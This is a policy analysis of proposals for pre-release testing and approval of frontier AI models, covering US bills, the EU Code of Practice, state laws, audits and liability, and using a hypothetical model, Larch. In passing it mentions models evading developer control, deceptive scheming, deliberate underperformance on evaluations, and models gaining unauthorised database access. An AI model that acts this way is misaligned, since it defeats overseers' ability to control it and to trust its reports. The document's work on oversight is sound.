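In most recent proposals, the developer's evidence would take the form of a safety case. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Builders and operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce safety cases, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

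Suppose Larch's developer wants to offer the model through its own servers. The developer's main claim is that the release will not make serious attacks on hospitals or power grids appreciably more likely. It argues that an attacker would have to get past several barriers, and it makes a smaller claim about each. The table gives an invented example.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
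|---|---|---|
| Larch cannot break into a well-defended network by itself. | With its safeguards off, it failed 30 out of 30 attempts on a simulated network. | Would it succeed with more time or better tools? |
| Safeguards stop it from helping with easier attacks. | Red-teamers found two jailbreaks in 500 hours, and the developer fixed both. | Do the fixes also stop small variations? |
| The developer would notice misuse. | Its monitoring caught 47 of 50 staged attacks within an hour. | What if an attacker divided the work among many accounts? |
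| A thief could not take the model and remove its safeguards. | An outside security firm tried to reach the weights and failed. | Could a foreign intelligence service do it? |

The case could fail even if all this evidence is accurate, because the first claim covers only what Larch can do by itself. A skilled hacker working with Larch might finish in two days what used to take a month, and none of the tests covers that. A reviewer who noticed the gap could ask for an uplift trial with professional hackers, or approve Larch without the tools it needs to work on outside networks. Similarly, Belfield writes that regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the evidence fell short.

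A known weakness of safety cases is that whoever writes them wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A reviewer of AI safety cases would therefore need the time and skill to look for what the developer had left out.

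Belfield suggests that developers might first have to submit a safety case before a large training run, with evidence about the capabilities they expect and their plans for testing and security. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. An earlier review would address some dangers that a review at release misses, such as theft of the model or harm from its use inside the company. But the evidence would be weaker, because the developer would have to predict the abilities of a model it had not finished training.

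### American proposals for a gate

Several American proposals would bar developers from releasing a model until a condition is met, though the condition varies. Their supporters consider the voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order too weak. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained on the day of the order that it "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

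The oldest of these proposals is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its sponsors are concerned about loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deceptive "scheming", and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labour markets. The bill lets the Department of Energy choose the tests, but requires methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks expected in the real world. Some of the listed incidents are very broad. Loss of control, for example, includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, which would arguably cover a model ignoring a request to write in French.

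The bill bars a developer from releasing a covered system unless it takes part in the testing programme and hands over the code, training data or weights on request. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", but the bill creates none, since it sets no pass mark and gives no official the job of approving a model. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release its system. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, possibly including licences, so the bill postpones the choice between a fixed list and open-ended approval.

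The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the congressman Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to approval. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before the first release and again after substantial changes. The bill specifies a review of capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It does not include acting against human instructions, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. The NSA would interpret the results and recommend changes, which the developer would generally have to make before release.

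The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review only once, by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would move the burden of proof back to the government. Under the drug law of 1938, a drug could similarly go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA's reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Congress ended automatic clearance in 1962. An NSA reviewer with serious but unproven doubts on the sixtieth day would be in a weaker position than Kelsey, unless the regulations allowed the agency to reject an incomplete file.

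Senate negotiators were discussing a much more open standard in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators wanted to let the government block an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. A later Reuters report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products.

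Almost everything in this plan depended on judgement. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Court review could make the government's decisions more consistent over time, as judges explained what the duty required. But the courts might have few cases to decide, because few companies make frontier models and a company that needed an answer within weeks might prefer to negotiate with the government.

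The most recent proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It would require independent safety testing and ban the most dangerous systems outright. The institute's reasons are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human control. Congress could define the banned systems in the law or let an official judge each one. The proposal would require testing before developers *use* a system as well as before they release it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, restricts deployment only when someone outside the company gets access, so a developer could run an untested model internally for months.

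## The case for fixing the risks and leaving the tests open

Under a middle position, the law names the harms that developers must prevent and the care they must take, while people closer to the technology choose the tests and change them as models improve. This demands less of officials than a fixed list, which works only if they choose good tests and replace them in time, or open-ended approval, which requires them to judge every model well.

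The argument for fixing the risks but not the tests is that the risks change more slowly. Governments have tried to prevent biological warfare since at least 1925, when the Geneva Protocol banned it, and they will still be trying in ten years, but a biology benchmark may be useless within months. If a statute forbids releasing a model that gives serious help in making a pathogen, Larch's developer knows what to prevent, and evaluators can move from a quiz to an uplift trial without waiting for the legislature.

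Someone still has to choose the tests, and if developers do, someone else has to check their choices. The European Union gives that job to a regulator, and the leading American bill gives most of it to private organisations.

### How specific a requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and rules as a matter of degree. For each requirement, they ask how specific it should be at most and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluation and the security of model weights, and expect the answers to differ between practices.

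On the first question, they think general principles suit cases where the regulator is unsure which behaviour would best serve its aim. Model evaluation is largely such a case today, because most experts agree that developers should look for dangerous capabilities but not on how to do it. A rule on reporting stolen model weights could already set an exact number of days.

The second question matters because a statute can state a duty in vague terms that lower-level rules make precise. The table gives an invented example for biological weapons.

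| Legal level | Who writes it | What it might require | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Developers must prevent serious help with biological weapons. | Years |
| Regulation | Government agency | Developers must test for this capability before release, with safeguards off. | A year or so |
| Code or technical standard | Experts, companies and officials | The tests must include human volunteers or expert red-teamers. | Months |
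| Company framework | Developer | Larch will face an uplift trial with 60 volunteers and a stated threshold. | Weeks |

Schuett and colleagues would class a law requiring developers to follow a named evaluation protocol as a specific rule. Their recommendations suggest that the law should start with a general duty to evaluate, and that the protocol should be settled at a lower level until the science matures. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise.

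The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. These conditions make close oversight necessary but also hard to provide.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

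The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, but the Act does not specify which tests to use. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

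The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

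The chapter specifies four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must assess all four systemic risks for every covered model. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, so the list is a minimum.

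For each risk, the developer describes how the model could cause the harm, evaluates the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The developer itself then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance that include measurable tiers of risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model under the code until it has reduced the risk.

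The code mentions question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations as possible methods but doesn't require any one of them for every risk. Instead, it sets standards for the quality of evaluations. They must be at least state of the art, and their results must be reproducible by others and informative about real use. Elicitation must match what a realistic attacker could achieve and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The testing team needs suitable qualifications, enough time and computing power, and adequate access to the model. Some testing should be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour.

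A "state of the art" requirement stays current without anyone amending the code, because a developer that kept using an outdated benchmark would fall below the standard. But companies do much of the research that defines the state of the art, and a regulator with few specialists may find it hard to contradict them.

Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. They are exempt if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified. There is also a lighter process for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design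 or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A small, cheap version of Larch would probably qualify for the lighter path, and fully testing every such model would waste the time of evaluators, who are scarce. But the lighter path relies partly on automated benchmarks, and AISI has warned against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its safety framework and, by the time of release, a Model Report. The report describes the model, documents the evaluations and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days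 later. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to reply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the AI Office can recognise a weak evaluation in a well-written report, or whether it would order a popular model off the market.

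### The FRONTIER Act

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state laws with international approaches by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The main attempt to put this into US federal law began in June 2026, when Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and given CAISI $300 million over three years. The auditing requirements and a freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

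*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as one bill, so its authors split it up. In July they introduced the frontier safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must happen in one of three ways: the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

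The bill's standard of care requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This may be more permissive than it sounds. Suppose Larch has anticipated benefits of $30 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so on a simple reading Larch would meet the standard. Someone who gave extra weight to disasters could reach a different answer, and the bill does not specify which method to use.

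The duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model, including the results of any risk assessments under its safety framework. A "large" developer, which spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it sets risk thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them at least once a year.

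Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The audit could expose broken promises, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The bill therefore adds a stricter check for "very large" developers, those with at least 10 billion dollars of AI spending and revenue above 5 billion over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

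An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan naming its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explaining how they will keep pace with the technology. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding it adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. Officials would approve the tests without writing them, and different IVOs could use different tests.

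An IVO would have access to the developer's staff, records and systems, and would assess risks from internal use as well as from release. It would report to the developer and the government at least every six months. If it concluded that new capabilities had made an earlier finding invalid, it would have to send a further report within seven days. The developer would then have to explain how it planned to respond, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether the response was adequate.

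If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Developers have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control. The Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost 10 million dollars a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

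Even if officials met every deadline, a very large developer might have no IVO until about eighteen months after the law passed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable IVO received its licence.

The bill's effect on state law is still changing. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would override the frontier transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the bill, but she had not released the new text a week later (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). Under her proposal, a state might be able to require a specific test that Congress had left open.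 Developers could then face several lists of required tests, and somebody would have to decide which state laws counted as more protective.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the draft was based on the company's "Advanced AI Framework", published earlier in the year. The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in many respects. Developers would test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators assess them. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers would need safety frameworks and whistleblower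 protections, and that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

| | EU code | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Four named risks, plus any others the developer finds | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, caused by weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control | Harm on the same scale, caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
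| Outside check | External evaluators, with some exceptions | Annual auditors, plus licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can halt a model | European Commission | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The closed list of causes in Anthropic's draft would leave gaps. If Larch gave a terrorist group decisive help with a nerve agent that could kill 200 people, the Commerce Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, the government could not block Larch on that ground, because the draft's list does not include chemical weapons. The FRONTIER Act's list is also closed, but it is considerably longer.

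One reasonable argument for a short list is that the power to halt a model can be abused, and a vague definition of danger makes abuse easier. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this after the nearly three-week suspension in June 2026. That experience also gives the company a direct interest in narrowing the power.

The requirement for a court order serves the same purpose. A judge in Washington would have to agree before a suspension began, and no other federal body could halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and courts generally cannot review it until the Secretary issues a final order. A developer could therefore lose weeks of business before a judge looked at the evidence. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but a judge with no technical staff might be reluctant to halt a major product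 over a disputed evaluation.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His assessment seems right about the power to halt a model. The draft would make it harder for the government to act on weak evidence, but also on strong evidence of a danger outside the list.

### Evaluators and their clients

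Both American proposals let developers choose and pay their evaluators. An evaluator that expects to lose its largest client after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one, especially since only a handful of companies would need its services.

How auditors are paid can strongly affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a field experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging a frontier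 model, so an AI evaluator would have even more room to be lenient without obviously lying.

Supporters of the American proposals reply that payment need not depend on the result. Anthropic's draft forbids linking the two, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for annual auditors. For IVOs, the Act leaves the details to regulations on funding and conflicts of interest. But a rule against paying for good results does not stop a developer from replacing an evaluator that reports bad ones. The Gujarat trial suggests a stronger remedy, which is for the Commerce Department to collect fees from developers and assign each one an IVO.

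Competition between IVOs could also lower standards. In principle, it should encourage them to invent better and cheaper tests, but their customers are developers, who may prefer an easy test to a good one. European regulation of medical devices has had this problem, since manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that certify their products. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone while a German body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. After the EU tightened its rules for certifiers in 2017, fewer bodies qualified, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to have older devices recertified.

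The FRONTIER Act would deter IVOs from being lenient mainly by threatening their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified failed to meet the standard of care, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

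If only two or three IVOs existed, though, revoking one licence would leave developers with almost no choice, so officials might hesitate to do it. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take on the work if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection gives IVOs one less reason to be careful.

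A more basic objection is that the experts may not yet have adequate tests to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint with similar elements because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Leaving the tests open lets evaluators adopt better ones as they appear. Until adequate tests exist, an IVO that considers Larch too dangerous may have little more than its own opinion to support its disagreement with the developer.

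### Release without a prior decision

In a paper for Third Way, Sexton objects that under the FRONTIER Act, nobody outside the company has to decide whether a model is safe before its release. The developer must publish its report no later than the release, so the public could read about a dangerous capability on the day it became available. The IVO has to report every six months, but the bill sets no deadline for it to examine a new model. Larch's developer could release it a week after one report and replace it before the next.

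Supporters can reply that continuing oversight also covers models that the developer uses only internally or changes after release. An IVO with year-round access could also raise problems during training. A developer that released a model in breach of its own framework could face a court order to comply or a fine of up to $1 million a day.

That fine is small for the largest companies. Even the smallest very large developer, with revenue of 5 billion dollars over three years, takes in about 4.6 million dollars a day and could afford to pay for some time. The court order is the more serious threat, but only if the framework contained a clear promise that the developer broke.

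The bill is weaker when a model is too risky but disaster is not imminent. An IVO could recommend changes, and the developer would have to describe how it planned to respond, but the bill does not expressly require it to make the changes. An emergency order is available only if the catastrophic risk is "present or impending". If an IVO found that Larch would probably help someone carry out a major attack within the next five years, lawyers could argue for months about whether that risk was impending, and Larch could stay on sale in the meantime.

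Congress could narrow this gap by requiring a signed IVO opinion on each new model before release. Even if the IVO could not veto the release, a developer that released a model its own verifier had called unsafe would do so knowingly.

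## The case against a government release decision

Some critics oppose both a required list of tests and a reviewer who can refuse a release. They accept that developers should test their models, but would let each developer choose the tests and decide when to release. They would rely on publicity, lawsuits and outside auditors to punish carelessness.

AISI, which evaluates models itself, did not think the science was mature enough to certify a model as safe, and NIST's guidance on uplift trials is still a draft. If experts cannot reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, officials will sometimes block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, which the public will then trust too much.

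An official test is also hard to replace. Officials have to propose the change, collect comments and defend the result. Companies that built their products around the old test have reason to resist. American car safety rules required separate high and low beams, which ruled out adaptive headlights that dim only the part of the beam facing other drivers. Toyota asked for a change in 2013, but the regulator didn't allow adaptive headlights until 2022, long after European drivers had them.

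Even a law that specifies no tests can become outdated, because it has to identify the models it covers. In a paper on regulating companies instead of models, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that thresholds based on training computation may not last and that a regulator might struggle to keep them up to date.

Opponents of official tests may still want common ones. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, favours a standard set of benchmarks, but one produced by the free market. Governments already use such tests. CAISI ranked the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against its rivals using nine widely used public benchmarks and only one of its own. In a market, a better benchmark can replace a worse one without anyone's permission. However, customers will pay to learn whether a model writes good code, while few benefit from learning whether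 it could help a stranger make a pathogen. The market will therefore probably produce too few tests of the most serious dangers.

### Delay and competition

Review delays a model's benefits as well as its dangers. If Larch can find flaws in hospital software, attackers have longer to exploit those flaws while officials review it. A similar problem arose in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can exploit weaknesses in widely used software. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, 50 organisations were using it to find and fix flaws when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 more. Officials cited national security, and wider access may well have increased the risk of misuse. But without access, those 70 organisations couldn't use the model to find and fix flaws, a harm that a reviewer worried about blame for an attack might overlook.

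The article also argues that required tests would put American developers behind foreign ones and might help large companies shut out open-source competitors. The cost of a review alone is unlikely to do this, since a company that can afford a frontier training run can usually afford a few million dollars for testing. A delay could do more damage to a start-up with one product and little cash. Developers that publish their weights cannot recall them once people have copied them, so a reviewer who required the ability to withdraw a model would never approve their models.

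A release decision also focuses attention on the developer, although many risks depend on how other businesses use the model. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing them at the frontier. A bank regulator knows more about fraud than a general AI reviewer does. But a bank regulator could do little about a model that helped someone outside any regulated industry make a weapon.

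### The power to refuse

A power to block dangerous models could also be used against companies that annoy the government. Opponents' best evidence is the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. In March, Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the White House responded by banning all military use of the model. Several weeks later, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. One of its stated concerns, whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, was a customer's worry about supply and had little to do with safety.

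The Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models in June, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. A developer that needs the government's permission to release its next model might conclude from these events that criticising the government is risky, even though they do not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic.

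Ramzanali and Lenhart draw the opposite lesson from June. They want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, because informal pressure is less transparent and accountable than a statute. Their argument weakens the case against a formal power, because if Congress does nothing, officials will still be able to suspend a model under export law, and companies will have no deadlines or standards to hold those officials to.

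### Licensing and free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require permission before someone may speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A developer that wanted to publish Larch's weights could make much the same argument.

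A free-speech challenge might not win. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. People run model weights and hardly ever read them, so a judge could treat a restriction on releasing them the same way. Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

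If the free-speech objection succeeded, it would do more damage to open-ended approval than to a fixed list. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof. Supporters of open-ended approval want the developer to carry that burden. A list with clear pass marks would leave officials less room to favour some speakers over others, and a court order like the one in Anthropic's draft bill would come closer still to what *Freedman* requires.

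Disclosure laws are also somewhat vulnerable to this objection. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A law requiring developers to publish test results should be easier to defend, because test results are more factual than those definitions.

### What developers must disclose before release

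Three states have already enacted the main alternative to a government release decision. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), the bill would have required audits, created a regulatory board and banned some releases. The state then adopted a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which begins in 2028 according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national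 standard.

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares what a large developer has to do under each law and under the White House accord.

| | Tests it must run | What it must publish by release day | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those in its own framework | Its framework, basic facts about the model, and summaries of its risk assessments and their results | None required, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part |
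| New York RAISE Act | Those in its own framework | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Those in its own framework | Closely similar | Annual audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | None named, though it agrees to monitor areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Nothing specified | An auditor or evaluator that it chooses |

None of the state laws specifies a test or a result that would stop a release. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, applies safeguards and uses third parties. If Larch's framework called for one chemistry quiz and a short red-teaming exercise, the developer could comply by running both and publishing a summary on release day. It could also remove trade secrets and security details from the published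 version if it explained the redactions and kept the full text for five years. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions.

The New York act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a release gate, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

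The laws make a company's own promises legally binding. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework, publishes a misleading statement about it or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

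In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also support the law, but mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Regulators still have to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how to identify the incident reports that matter. The report calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation and predicts that many governments will want assurance about safety testing before they allow a release. Its support for disclosure is therefore compatible with a later release gate.

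### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Developers publish their own claims about their models, and incident reports are meant to show what went wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which both states define on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Larch broke into another company's database during training and copied customer records, without deceiving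 its developer or hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. Singer and colleagues, who note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

California also protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to maintain an internal process for such reports. An engineer might know that a developer left a bad result out of its published summary, which no reader could discover alone. The New York act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws.

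### Liability and voluntary audits

Opponents of a release decision also point to lawsuits as a safeguard. Under ordinary negligence law, someone harmed by a model can seek compensation by showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. This gives the developer a financial reason to test well, without an official having to decide in advance which tests are needed. New York's act creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights alone, and a victim's lawyers could use a developer's failure to follow its safety framework as evidence of carelessness.

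The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in 1984. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, which is true of frontier developers. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. In the earlier example, Larch has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $5 billion. If its developer could pay at most $50 billion, its expected loss from lawsuits would be only $500 million. If victims also had only an even chance of proving that the disaster would not have happened without Larch, the developer's expected loss would fall to $250 million.

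Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and insurers might demand their own tests before covering a model, but compensation cannot undo deaths. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, and that only licensing and testing beforehand work against a catastrophe.

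Early versions of two California bills from 2025 tried to encourage AI auditing without requiring audits or pre-release tests. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, much like the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act, but developers could choose not to use them. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage, which would have rewarded outside testing but weakened the threat of liability. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

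The White House accord also relies on voluntary auditing. Each company agrees to monitor its models and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls, and an outside auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could still pass, as with the FRONTIER Act's annual audits. The signatories do accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

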